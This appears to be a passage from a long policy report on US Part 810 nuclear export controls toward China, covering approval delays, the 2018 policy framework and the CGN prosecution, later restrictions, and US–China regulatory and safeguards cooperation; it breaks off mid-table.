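| Stage | Target | Median, all cases | Median, deemed exports | Median, other exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
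| Initial review in the Energy Department | 30 days | 71 days | 122 days | 66 days |
| Other agencies' review, including foreign assurances | 30 days | 105 days | 49 days | 122.5 days |
| Final review and the Secretary's decision | None | 125 days | 285 days | 113.5 days |

The Department missed its target for the initial stage in 80 cases and for the interagency stage in 85. The final stage had the longest median overall, largely because of deemed exports. For technology going to a foreign organization, the slowest stage was the other agencies' review.

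Excluding deemed exports, the interagency stage for China took from 46 to 749 days. The final stage took a median of 127 days for China and 100 for the United Arab Emirates. In Bowen's data for 2007 to 2015, the whole process averaged 487 days for China and 193 for the Emirates. The final stage can explain only a small part of that gap, so most of it probably arose earlier, while US officials waited for assurances or debated the policy risks.

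The State Department had the longest median response time of the agencies, at 86 days, partly because it often had to wait for a foreign government. In the later data Bowen obtained, it answered two applications for the United Arab Emirates in 17 and 29 days but took 206, 293 and 308 days to answer three for other countries.

Delays inside the Energy Department were more avoidable. Its lawyers' concerns about how staff had prepared the paperwork held up ten applications. The final stage of one, involving Indian nationals at a US nuclear facility, took 241 days, although the Secretary approved the application within two weeks of receiving it.

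### Did the process get faster?

Decisions had become much slower before they sped up. Specific authorizations took about 130 days on average in the 1990s, according to Bowen, and close to 400 days in the years before his study. In his data on 24 authorizations that the Secretary signed between 2014 and May 2017, applications for China averaged 812 days and the rest 386. The overall average was 493 days, which implies that only about six of the 24 were for China, so one very slow case could have raised the Chinese average considerably.

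Approvals were faster in fiscal year 2019. Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2019* (2020) summarizes the official figures, which section 3136 requires NNSA to publish each year. The 24 applications the Secretary approved took nine months on average, or about six months excluding the China applications that the government had put on hold before it issued its 2018 policy.

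NNSA presented this as a 50% reduction over a few years. Morgan Lewis was not sure how much credit NNSA deserved. Deemed exports need no foreign assurances, so a larger share of them could have lowered the average even if the process had not improved. The average also excludes the China cases on hold, whose delays matter most to anyone who wants to work with a Chinese plant.

The Department has rarely refused applications. It denied none from 2008 through 2013. Of the 48 it closed in fiscal year 2019, the Secretary approved 24 and denied four, applicants withdrew 15, and officials returned five without action.

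These numbers probably make the system look more open than it is, because some companies may withdraw when they expect a refusal and others never apply. One US exporter told GAO that Chinese clients had advised it not to bid if the work would need a specific authorization. A Chinese operator with a safety problem may prefer a slightly worse service from a non-US supplier if it can get it this year.

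US competitors appear to face shorter waits. Bowen cites a 2012 comparison by Pillsbury that listed official processing periods of 15 days in South Korea, 25 to 45 days in Russia, 90 days in Japan and nine months in France. Actual processing times can differ widely from official ones, as they have in the US.

### Proposals to speed up decisions

Bowen's simplest proposal was to return to the practice before about 2005, when the Secretary could sign an approval "subject to the receipt of assurances". This let officials finish their review while the State Department waited for a foreign government to provide them. Later Secretaries signed only after the assurances had arrived.

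GAO's medians for exports other than deemed exports add up to 302 days if the stages run one after another. If the whole final review took place during the interagency stage, the total would fall to about 189 days. Both totals are rough, because medians for separate stages do not add up exactly. The company would still have to wait for the assurances before starting work, and in the case of the Chinese university, this change could not have shortened the 645-day wait itself.

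In 2013 the Energy Department acknowledged that slow decisions created business risks, and it began a program to simplify reviews and help the State Department obtain assurances sooner. It also agreed with GAO's recommendation to set realistic targets for every stage. By 2020 NNSA had an online application system and standard templates, and it could review most applications in parallel with the State Department. This met part of Bowen's proposal, though it is unclear whether the Secretary had resumed signing before assurances arrived.

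Bowen also wanted "fast track" approvals for certain activities in countries with strong nonproliferation commitments. A company would notify the Department and could treat 45 days of silence as approval, once any necessary assurances had arrived. He modeled this on the operational safety route, but the Department had already refused in 2015 to treat silence as consent.

Another dispute was over whether the Secretary could delegate approvals. The Department held that section 161n of the Atomic Energy Act barred delegating even minor decisions. Bowen saw no benefit in having the Secretary personally approve renewals, new hires, or advice to existing reactors under IAEA safeguards. He asked the Department to reconsider and, if it would not, asked Congress to change the law. He pointed to the NRC, whose commissioners review only its more sensitive export applications and leave most of the others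 to staff.

The bar on delegation appears to have ended by fiscal year 2019. In its report for that year, NNSA told Congress that the Secretary "did not delegate approval of any applications", which would make little sense if delegation were still illegal. Delegation would probably help least with China, where the political risk gives officials a reason to refer the decision to their superiors.

Bowen's one proposal specifically about China was a classified study of the risks and benefits of nuclear technology transfers. It would compare American technology with what China could buy from other countries or develop itself. The study could spare officials from repeating the same argument over every application. It might also lead them to refuse more applications, if it showed that American technology was further ahead than they had thought.

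### The 30-day deadline of May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump set a new deadline in Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025). The Energy Secretary must approve or deny each request within 30 days, but this period starts only when the application is complete and the department has finished its analysis. It also excludes time spent waiting for the State Department's concurrence and for foreign assurances.

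These exclusions cover much of the delay for China. If the order had applied to the computer program for the Chinese university, neither the wait for Beijing's assurance nor the initial review, which takes a median of 71 days, would have counted. The order could still meaningfully shorten the final stage, which took about four months in the older data. It also puts pressure on the Defense Department, which took an average of 66 days to give its views in Bowen's small sample.

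A company cannot enforce the deadline in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government. The Department's earlier 30-day targets are also a discouraging precedent. But a presidential order carries more weight than an internal target, and officials now have to reach a decision by the deadline instead of leaving an application open indefinitely.

The Energy Department was still carrying out the order in June 2026, when it announced more automation of its online licensing system. It also announced that Thailand had joined the list of approved destinations, bringing the total to 51. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026) explains that companies with pending applications for eligible work there could withdraw them. China cannot easily join the list, because a country must have a 123 agreement and raise no other US policy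 or security concerns.

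## What did the 2018 policy on China permit and forbid?

Decisions on China start from a policy that the Department of Energy published on October 11, 2018. It set out which exports officials would approve by default, which they would deny by default, and which they would refuse outright. Officials would approve help with operational safety by default, unless it was for CGN or included source code.

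### The case against CGN and Allen Ho

The treatment of CGN stems from a criminal case. In April 2016 a federal grand jury in Tennessee indicted CGN, its senior adviser Szuhsiung (Allen) Ho, and a consulting company that Ho ran from his home in Delaware. Ho was a nuclear engineer and a naturalized US citizen. Prosecutors alleged that, beginning in 1997, he had recruited American experts to help CGN without the Secretary of Energy's authorization, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*. He and CGN allegedly paid the experts and arranged their travel to China. Courthouse News reported that at least one of the experts worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility.

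CGN wanted help with a small reactor program, an advanced fuel assembly, and detectors fixed inside the reactor core. It also wanted help with the "verification and validation" of reactor computer programs, or checking that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match real measurements. The charge concerned expert help, not stolen blueprints. In 2009 Ho allegedly told experts he was trying to recruit that "China has the budget to spend" and that the aim was for China to design and manufacture its own nuclear instrumentation.

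According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*, the help was meant to let CGN design and make reactor components faster and at lower cost. Some of it also sounds like safety work, because detectors in the core can warn operators that part of the fuel is running too hot, and engineers check safety programs in much the same way as design programs. The case therefore gives reason to doubt that officials can recognize safety help from its subject alone. It does not show that anyone abused the safety routes in Part 810, because Ho was charged with working without authorization, not with mislabeling the work to obtain it.

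Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorization. According to King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case*, prosecutors agreed to drop the remaining counts, including a charge of conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of China. Later that year the court sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a year of supervised release, and fined him $20,000.

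The original nuclear charge against Ho carried a maximum of life in prison because it alleged that he intended to give China an advantage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Pleads Guilty to Violating the Atomic Energy Act* gives the maximum after his plea as ten years. The lower maximum suggests that Ho did not have to admit that intent.

CGN was still under indictment in October 2018. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China's Illegal Diversion* (2018) described the charge as conspiring "to steal U.S. nuclear technology". That wording is stronger than the actual charge, since a company could have applied to provide at least some of the same help legally.

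### The review of 2017 and the requests on hold

In 2017 the White House National Security Council began reviewing civil nuclear exports to China. The FBI and the intelligence agencies joined the agencies that normally handle these exports. A US official said the review was a response to China's growing efforts to acquire American technology, partly by illicit means, for military and commercial advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018) records this explanation and the more specific military concerns behind it.

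Officials said that China might use small modular reactors (much smaller than ordinary power reactors) or other designs to improve reactors for disputed islands in the South China Sea. They also mentioned floating power plants there and propulsion for submarines and other naval vessels. A reactor that fits on a barge or an island has more obvious military uses than a large plant on the Chinese coast, which helps to explain why the policy was so strict on small reactors.

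The department also told the Congressional Research Service that new intelligence, together with the CGN case, had "raised the risk level" beyond what was evident in 2015. An official said that more resources had gone into intelligence reviews of these transfers since Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence a formal role. Outsiders cannot check the department's assessment because it did not publish the intelligence.

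Applications waited during the review. Companies had been unable to get decisions on technology or equipment for China since 2017, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*. The Energy Department said "nearly 30" Part 810 requests were affected. From 2008 through 2013, the Secretary had granted about 15 specific authorizations a year worldwide, so the backlog for China alone equaled about two years of approvals at that rate.

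### The policy in outline

The policy, the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, divides exports into technology, equipment and material.

| Export | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, under Part 810 | Changes or extensions to authorizations for technology transferred before 2018, except for small light water and advanced reactors; new technology for operational safety; new technology needed to support the sale of a commercially available item | Small light water reactors; advanced reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant; other new technology transfers after January 1, 2018; anything for CGN |
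| Equipment and components, licensed by the NRC | Continuing projects such as AP1000 and CAP1000 reactors; major identical components for the CAP1400; small pressurized water or advanced reactors, if the buyer learns only how to install and operate them | Items related to direct economic competition with the United States, such as the Hualong One reactor; unique US components for the CAP1400; anything for CGN |
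| Nuclear material | New licences, and changes or extensions to existing ones | Anything for CGN |

The CAP1000 and CAP1400 are Chinese reactors based on the AP1000, and the Hualong One is a Chinese design that competes with American reactors for export orders. For technology and equipment, any presumption of approval also applies only if a check finds nothing adverse about the end user.

The Energy Department told the Congressional Research Service that it could approve a request in a presumptively denied category only if the United States could develop and enforce measures to reduce the proliferation risk sufficiently. It could also deny a request in a presumptively approved category if the risk was too great. For some technology transfers, the Chinese government confirms that it will apply the 123 agreement's nonproliferation obligations. That assurance alone would probably not be enough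 to approve a presumptively denied request, because the United States must be able to enforce the measures.

For equipment and material, the presumptions are recommendations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that makes the final decision. The NRC's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* states that the commission evaluates the executive branch's judgment as part of its own licensing process.

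The policy generally favors selling a finished product over teaching the buyer how to make one. This is clearest for small pressurized water reactors. By default, officials would lean toward letting a US company sell equipment with operating instructions, but toward blocking it from transferring the design. A buyer can still learn by taking the equipment apart, but that is slower than receiving the drawings and the reasons behind them.

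The policy reflects economic concerns as well as military risk. Its presumption against exporting equipment for the Hualong One is explicitly about competition with US industry. For Chinese buyers other than CGN, officials weigh risks to US economic security, the risk of military diversion, and the risks posed by the parties to the deal.

### How the policy treats safety help

Without the safety exception, the presumption against new technology would cover most new safety knowledge. The exception reverses that presumption if a technical analysis confirms that the technology applies to operational safety and benefits it, and if officials are satisfied with the end user.

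New safety technology faces an extra requirement, the technical analysis. A company seeking to extend an authorization for ordinary reactor technology transferred in 2016 needs only a clean check on the end user to get the presumption of approval. A company with a new method for preventing accidents must also convince officials that the method works for that purpose. The requirement is reasonable given the department's earlier complaint that companies attached the safety label to other services, but it means that officials examine new safety help more closely than some older commercial technology.

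The policy's requirement that the technology benefit safety also goes beyond Part 810, which counts help as operational safety if it makes a reactor better able to meet recognized safety standards. Officials applying the policy also ask whether the particular reactor would benefit. A company offering a flood barrier to a plant on high ground could fail this test, even if the barrier met an international standard.

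The policy does not state how large the benefit must be, or how officials should treat technology that improves both safety and output. For Chinese buyers other than CGN, officials are supposed to weigh the risks of the export against its "economic and strategic benefits". The policy does not list safety as a separate benefit. An official could count a lower risk of a serious accident as a strategic benefit to the United States, but the policy does not require this.

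It is also unclear how the policy affects the shorter route for existing reactors under IAEA safeguards. The policy's stated scope, "technology exports under 10 CFR part 810", is broad enough to include that route, which needs written approval anyway. The policy probably matters most for the many Chinese reactors that do not qualify for the shorter route.

The exception does not cover equipment. Suppose a Hualong One plant owned by a company other than CGN needs both advice on its emergency cooling system and a US-made component for it. Officials would initially be inclined to approve the advice if it met the conditions, but the component might face a presumption of denial because of the reactor type. The plant might then have to buy the part elsewhere.

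Safety advice for a small reactor already in operation also falls into two categories: operational safety, where officials presume approval, and small reactor technology, where they presume denial. The policy has no rule for which takes priority. The policy's strict treatment of small reactors elsewhere suggests that officials would start from denial, but a company could reasonably argue that giving advice on running an existing reactor reveals much less than sharing its design.

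### The bar on CGN

The safety exception does not apply to CGN. The policy sets a presumption of denial for "any transfer" to the company, its subsidiaries or related entities, including extensions of existing authorizations. A US company already advising a CGN plant on safety would therefore probably be refused an extension when its authorization ran out.

CGN operates roughly half of China's power reactors, so this limit removes much of what the exception could achieve. Ownership also matters more than reactor type. In its version, the NRC presumes denial of any licence for the Lufeng plant, which CGN owns.

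Two arguments support including safety help in the bar. First, US officials would have good reason to doubt any promise by CGN to use a safety method only for safety. CGN had allegedly obtained American expertise in secret for almost two decades, and the help included checking reactor programs, which a company could easily present as safety work. Second, blocking all help puts more pressure on CGN to answer the charges.

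The main argument against applying the presumption of denial to safety help for CGN is that an accident at one of its plants would harm the same people whether or not the company had answered an American indictment. The policy could have kept the presumption for CGN's design work and allowed narrow safety help to its operating plants, under stricter conditions than for other companies. This exception would have given CGN little commercial benefit. But officials would have had to rely on their own judgment of what counted as safety help, and they had most reason to doubt that judgment with CGN.

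The bar lasts until the US government is "satisfied with CGN engagement on its indictment with the U.S. legal system". The policy does not define what engagement would be enough. The government might accept an appearance in court, or it might expect a guilty plea or a settlement.

CGN can still receive advice from IAEA staff and public information, because neither needs officials' approval. The 48-hour emergency route is less certain because the policy has no exception for emergencies. Officials could object to its use, although they would be very unlikely to do so while a reactor was releasing radioactivity.

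### The refusal of source code

Under the policy, officials will not approve exports of source code for "computer programs, systems, or components", or of "certain engineering and manufacturing techniques" that the policy does not identify. This is stricter than a presumption of denial, which officials can overturn. The Secretary presumably could still legally approve such an export, since the policy is guidance rather than law, but no company could count on it.

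Source code is the version of a program that people can read and edit. A user can run a compiled version without seeing the source code. The distinction matters for reactor safety because engineers use programs to predict how water, steam and fuel would behave in accidents that nobody can safely stage at a real plant, such as a large pipe breaking.

Read literally, the refusal bars a US company from sending the source code. If the request otherwise qualifies as operational safety, this reading allows the company to run the analysis for a Chinese plant and send the results. It may also allow the company to send a compiled program, which the Chinese engineers could use but not fully inspect.

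Suppose a program predicts that the metal tubes around the fuel would reach 1,150°C in a certain accident, and the safety limit is 1,200°C (these figures are invented). The plant seems to have a margin of 50 degrees. The engineers can change inputs such as the flow of cooling water and see how the temperature responds. But they cannot see that the program uses a heat transfer formula fitted to a different type of fuel, and that the true temperature would be 5% higher, at about 1,208°C, which is over the limit.

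The engineers might still find the error by comparing the program's predictions with experiments, but they would need the source code to trace the cause and correct it themselves. Otherwise they would have to ask the American supplier to do it, and the supplier might need authorization for the extra work.

The case for refusing source code is that engineers can use it to adapt the program to other reactors. A program that predicts fuel temperatures in a power plant can help engineers design a more powerful core, and some of its methods could be useful for a naval reactor. Once a Chinese organization has the code, US officials have little chance of finding out how the organization uses it. A compiled program can also help a designer, but only for the reactors and conditions that the supplier built it to handle.

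Part 810's exemptions probably limit the effect of the refusal. Anyone can send code that is already freely available, and the NRC can probably still share programs with foreign regulators under its own authority. The refusal mainly affects code that belongs to companies, including the software in digital safety systems, which shut a reactor down when instruments detect a problem.

### Five requests under the policy

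The table applies the policy to five invented requests from US companies. None of the plants belongs to CGN unless the table says so.

| Request | Officials start from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to an operating plant on keeping its cooling pumps running after a power failure | Approval | New technology for operational safety |
| The same advice to a CGN plant | Denial | Any transfer to CGN |
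| An emergency cooling design for a new small light water reactor | Denial | Small reactor technology |
| Source code for a program that models accidents at an operating plant | Refusal | Source code |
| Coolant pumps for an AP1000 under construction | Approval | Equipment for a continuing project |

The first and second requests differ only in the buyer. They have the same technical content and could reduce the chance of an accident by the same amount. For the first, the company still has to pass the technical analysis and the end-user check.

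The third request might prevent more harm than the first because it comes at the design stage. But it involves the kind of knowledge that officials feared China would use at sea. The company could ask officials to overturn the presumption of denial, but it would need safeguards against military use that the United States could enforce inside a Chinese design office.

For the fourth request, the company's best option is to change what it offers. It could run the program in the United States and send the Chinese plant a report, which might qualify as operational safety help. The report would cover the plant's current condition, but the plant would have to request a new one whenever it changed its fuel or equipment.

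The fifth request shows that officials did not rank exports by military risk alone. In a 2015 assessment, the US government shared the critics' concern about the military value of the AP1000's sealed pumps. Yet the policy presumes approval for equipment that supports AP1000 construction, probably because refusing more pumps would have hurt US suppliers with contracts to fulfill and protected little, since China already had the pumps.

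### What officials and industry said

The Energy Department acknowledged a cost to American companies when it announced the policy, which it described as balancing long-term risks to US security and economic interests against "the immediate impact to the U.S. nuclear industrial base".

The department also sent the policy to the people who manage contracts at its national laboratories. In *PF 2019-03 U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (Bashista and Hamilton, 2018), two senior procurement officials asked them to pass the policy to laboratory directors.

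Dan Lipman, a vice president of NEI, accepted that the government had legitimate concerns but said the commercial impact was "clearly significant", because US companies would lose access to the world's largest market for several technologies. NEI expected little effect on AP1000 exports that the government had already approved. US officials told reporters that existing NRC licences would remain in effect and that the "vast majority" of existing Part 810 authorizations would probably not change.

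NEI left operational safety out of its list of exports that officials would presume to approve. This may be only because the article was short, but it also fits the Energy Department's complaint in 2013 that companies had seldom used the operational safety route. If US suppliers earned little from safety advice to Chinese plants, they had little reason to notice the exception or to lobby for a wider one.

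The department and the NRC promised to meet applicants immediately to clear the backlog. Official figures for fiscal year 2019, the first under the policy, allow a rough estimate of what followed. The average time for all approvals rose from about six months to nine, and the estimate depends on how much the held China applications contributed to that rise.

The year's 24 approvals took nine months each on average, or 216 months in total. That total fits four held applications for China at 24 months each and 20 others at six months, or eight held applications at 15 months each and 16 others at six months. The Secretary therefore probably approved between four and eight of the nearly 30 held requests in the first year. Because the averages are rounded, the true number could lie outside this range. The averages also do not show whether any of the approvals were for safety help.

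### Further restrictions from 2019 to 2023

The government tightened its rules on CGN first. In 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. US companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the department is likely to deny it.

Until September 2021, companies could send CGN some radioactive material and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen used in some reactors and in nuclear weapons) under general licences, which are standing permissions that require no application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Suspending General License Authority To Export Radioactive Material and Deuterium* (2021) ended that permission and described the change as an extension of the 2018 framework. Companies could still apply for a specific licence, but they would face the presumption of denial.

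In August 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed a similar rule on exports to all of China. Its *Order Suspending General License Authority to Export Special Nuclear Material* (2023) requires companies to get a specific licence to send any Chinese buyer special nuclear material, source material (chiefly uranium and thorium) or deuterium for nuclear use. The commission gave little explanation beyond a need for better oversight. It left the stricter order on CGN in place.

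The Commerce Department added its own licence requirements for China in the same week. The items covered included generators and "other equipment for nuclear plants", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Tightens China-Related Nuclear Export Controls* (2023). The department cited China's expanding nuclear forces and its strategy of using civilian technology for military purposes, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Revises Export Controls Regarding Commercial Nuclear Commerce With China*.

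These changes affect safety work even though they do not alter the 2018 exception. The Commerce Department's new requirements cover software and technology as well as equipment, while the safety exception applies only to technology under Part 810. A company that wants to help a Chinese plant with both its reactor and its generator may therefore have a presumption of approval for the reactor work but face an uncertain review for the generator work.

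### The suspension of equipment licences in 2025

US companies were still seeking to supply Chinese plants in 2025. In early February, Curtiss-Wright, an American manufacturer, applied to export four reactor coolant pumps and two replacements for a reactor under construction at Sanmen, on China's east coast. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Curtiss-Wright Corporation; Export License Application* (2025) invited public comments on the request in April. Sanmen already had AP1000 reactors, so the pumps were probably the sealed type that had worried US officials in 2015.

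Reuters reported in June 2025 that the Commerce Department had suspended licences for nuclear plant parts. Two sources said the suspension affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Marine Link's version of the report, *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025). Reuters could not establish whether the department had acted because of the trade war with China, but a link is likely because the department suspended licences for jet engines at about the same time.

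It is unclear whether the department later restored the licences. In early July the United States lifted its restrictions on chip design software and ethane, but NTD's *US Lifts China Export Curbs on Chip Design Software, Ethane* could not confirm that the nuclear suspensions had ended. The government then let GE resume shipments of jet engines. Freifeld's Reuters report on that decision, *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China*, mentioned the nuclear suspensions again without reporting any change. Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China’s COMAC* stated that the United States was still blocking nuclear equipment, but it may have based this on the earlier reports, so it is weak evidence that the suspension lasted.

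A researcher affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences doubted that the suspension would hurt China much, arguing that China had made obvious progress in replacing imported nuclear parts and that US restrictions had "real teeth" for chips but not for nuclear power. The comment appears in the American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025), which also includes a warning that Westinghouse and other suppliers could lose a vast market because of the suspension. The Curtiss-Wright application suggests that China still wanted some American parts for new reactors. But if the researcher is broadly right, both US restrictions and the offer of safety help give Washington less influence over Chinese plants each year.

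### The position in late 2026

The 2018 policy appears to remain in force. The NRC last reviewed its version in October 2025 and still presented it as the current licensing policy, including the presumption of denial for CGN and the Lufeng site.

By June 2026, the US government had held off adding more than 100 companies, many of them Chinese, to the Entity List, although an interagency committee had approved additions the year before. The Standard's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) attributes the delay to a wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing and notes that the government had made no additions since October 2025. The delay affects only new listings, so CGN remains under the older restrictions, and a US company that wants to make a CGN reactor safer still faces a presumption of denial.

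## What did the joint nuclear safety and security projects do?

Much of the safety help the United States gave China never went through a commercial license. From 1981, the US nuclear regulator, the Energy Department and its laboratories worked directly with Chinese counterparts under agreements between the two governments. They trained Chinese regulators, taught Chinese scientists to account for plutonium and uranium, and helped build a security training center in Beijing. US officials turned down some Chinese requests, including one for coded locks on nuclear warheads.

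### Who approved the projects, and under what law?

Westinghouse needed a Part 810 authorization from the Energy Department for its exports in the AP1000 sale. At the same time, the NRC advised the Chinese regulator on the same reactors under its own agreement, and Part 810 exempts work that the NRC sponsors.

| Project | Who approved it on the US side | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Help to the Chinese regulator, from 1981 | NRC, after review by other agencies | Safety protocol under a 1979 science agreement; exempt from Part 810 |
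| Safeguards training, from 1984 | Energy Department, with State Department support | Probably the 1979 agreement |
| Laboratory program, from 1994 | State Department, then a group of six agencies | State Department letter; resembles the exchange programs that Part 810 generally authorizes |
| Peaceful uses agreement, 1998 | Energy Department | Separate agreement |
| Center of Excellence, 2011 | Energy Department, for the US government | Separate memorandum |
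| Research reactor conversions | Energy Department | Government project |
| Operator peer review | No approval for the review as such | Part 810 applies to controlled advice from American reviewers |

The NRC's position is the clearest. The status of the laboratory projects under Part 810 is less clear, because neither of the two main accounts by American participants names a provision. The accounts are *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, and *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (2011), by Arian Pregenzer, who was a senior scientist at Sandia, another weapons laboratory. The most likely explanation is that the State Department had approved the exchanges and the Energy Department ran them itself, so there was no outside applicant to license.

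The Massachusetts Institute of Technology did not have this advantage and had to get the Energy Department's authorization in the early 2000s to work with China on gas-cooled reactors, according to Yanliang Pan's history of the cooperation.

The government projects still faced scrutiny, and the laboratory program arguably drew more of it than a company would have. Congress also watched the projects, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2007 that overseeing the Energy Department's nuclear exchanges with China was part of Congress's role.

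### Helping the Chinese regulator

The NRC's cooperation with China began with a protocol in 1981. Its partner became China's National Nuclear Safety Administration, which has the same initials as the US agency that runs Part 810. According to Pan, the United States helped China build its ability to regulate civilian nuclear safety "nearly from scratch". NRC chairman Lando Zech toured the construction site of the Qinshan power plant in 1987 and told the Chinese regulator's new head that the protocol had led to an active program.

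The projects mainly trained people. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months, sometimes years, on assignments at the NRC and the national laboratories. Pan writes that they later took senior posts in China's civil nuclear establishment and introduced American practices there. Hecker also credits the collaboration with giving China a modern regulatory system. Both favor cooperation, and neither estimates what China would have built with help from other countries and the IAEA alone. But training future officials for that long is a plausible way to shape a new regulator.

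The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has similar arrangements with 50 countries, according to its *Bilateral Relations*, so the protocol was not a special favor to China. The two regulators kept extending it, and China's National Nuclear Safety Administration (1997) praised its "fruitful results" in a letter to the NRC's chairman about the next renewal. They signed a new version in August and September 2018, according to a library record of the U.S. Department of State's *Atomic energy* (2018). Weeks later, the Energy Department restricted commercial exports to China. The signing does not show how much work followed, but the US government evidently saw no contradiction between the two decisions.

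#### What the NRC shared on the AP1000

The busiest period came with the AP1000 reactor. On December 16, 2006, the Chinese government signed a memorandum with the Energy Department about buying four of them. The next day, the Chinese regulator asked the NRC for extensive help reviewing the design, inspecting components and training staff. In *Proposed Plan for Cooperation With China on the AP1000* (2007), Janice Dunn Lee, who ran the NRC's international office, set out how the agency's staff wanted to respond.

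The plan sorted documents by who owned them and whether they were already public. The NRC would share public rules, guidance, safety evaluations, test reports, and its questions to Westinghouse with the answers. It would consider non-public documents case by case. If the Chinese regulator wanted Westinghouse's proprietary information, the NRC would refer the regulator to Westinghouse, which had its own Part 810 authorization and contract.

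This rule was easy to apply, because officials did not have to judge whether each document was about safety or design. It also kept the NRC from giving away what Westinghouse was selling. Its weakness is that a public document can still be valuable, particularly when its author explains it. The Chinese regulator also asked for this kind of explanation. It proposed that its staff train on the job at the NRC for three to six months, and that American experts teach one- or two-week seminars in China, with the Chinese side paying their travel and living costs.

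The NRC did not need a Part 810 authorization, but Lee's staff coordinated the plan with the executive branch and discussed remaining concerns with the intelligence agencies. The staff would begin work in sensitive areas only after receiving clearance.

According to the plan, the NRC would gain little or nothing from reading Chinese reviews of issues it had already settled. Reviews of new issues could be useful, but inspections would help most. Because China was going to build the reactor first, NRC inspectors could watch manufacturers at work before the same firms supplied American plants. The staff proposed to join Chinese inspections only at factories that would also supply American plants. The plan assigned the equivalent of one full-time employee to this work and half of one to adapting and teaching the training material.

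The two regulators signed a memorandum on the AP1000 in May 2007. Three years later they added an exchange of inspectors under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum of Further Cooperation*, with each agency paying its own costs. Pan reports that lessons from licensing and building the Chinese reactors informed the AP1000 project at Vogtle in Georgia. Those lessons did not prevent Vogtle's main problem, a budget overrun of tens of billions of dollars.

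#### Sharing programs that model accidents

The Chinese regulator also wanted to join two NRC research programs built around computer codes. One code, TRACE, models how water and steam behave in a reactor. The other, MELCOR, models severe accidents. Member countries run the codes on their own problems and tell the NRC where the predictions are wrong.

Brian Sheron, who led the NRC's research office, reported in *Agreement on Nuclear Reactor Safety Research* (2009) that the NRC had finished negotiating China's entry for a three-year term, on the basis of "reasonable equity and reciprocity". The executive branch had approved it. Sheron valued foreign users because their reports improved the codes that the NRC relied on for its own licensing decisions.

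In 2018, nine years later, the Energy Department ruled out exports of source code to China. This is compatible with the NRC's decision, since a regulator can use a code and report its faults without necessarily receiving the source. But the Energy Department was mainly concerned that the United States would lose control of a shared program, while the NRC expected to get something in return. The NRC's view is easier to hold when the recipient is a regulator, because regulators don't sell reactors.

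### Safeguards training from 1984

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and soon needed people who could account for nuclear material to the agency's standards. That September Robert Keepin, a safeguards pioneer at Los Alamos, visited China to set up cooperation. The Energy Department then brought Chinese scientists to its laboratories for courses and long stays, and sent its own scientists to lecture in China.

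The subject was close to bookkeeping, but it involved a difficult measurement problem. Suppose a storage site starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 510 kg. If the staff measure 508 kg, the missing 2 kg could be a theft or a measurement error. They cannot tell if their instruments are accurate only to within 5 kg, but if the instruments are accurate to within half a kilogram, they know that something is wrong.

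Los Alamos specialized in instruments that identify and measure nuclear material without destroying or altering it. These instruments help an operator notice when material is missing, but they do little to help a country make more plutonium or design a better bomb. Few other kinds of nuclear knowledge improve security while contributing so little to weapons. The laboratories had also kept Chinese visitors away from classified information and sensitive facilities since the first exchanges in the 1970s.

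By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed extended stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York State. Hecker describes them as the foundation of China's safeguards system. They set up accounting programs, starting with the country's first two nuclear power plants, Qinshan and Daya Bay.

Daily practice changed more slowly. In March 1994 Hecker visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the civilian institute near the center of this cooperation, and found safety and security practices there "lax or non-existent". The institute's president, Sun Zuxun, had led the scientists sent for training. After ten years the training had produced capable specialists, but they had not yet changed how their own institute worked. Hecker has made some 40 visits in the thirty years since and says that conditions have improved dramatically.

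### The laboratory program of 1994

Hecker went to China in 1994 because he worried about the security of nuclear material in China's weapons complex, which the safeguards training did not cover. The Soviet Union had collapsed just over two years earlier, and the US laboratories were already helping Russian weapons institutes secure their material. He wanted to see whether China had similar problems.

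The approval took about two months. Hecker's laboratory sent a paper to Charles Curtis, the Under Secretary of Energy, at the end of May. The three US weapons laboratories followed with a joint proposal dated July 21. Later that month Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official, issued the letter that authorized scientific contact between the laboratories and their Chinese counterparts.

In October Hecker took four colleagues to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. His hosts listed eight subjects they hoped to work on with Los Alamos. The table compares their list with the topics the program eventually covered.

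| What the Chinese weapons scientists proposed | What the program covered |
|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation and safeguards | Protecting, controlling and accounting for nuclear material; export control |
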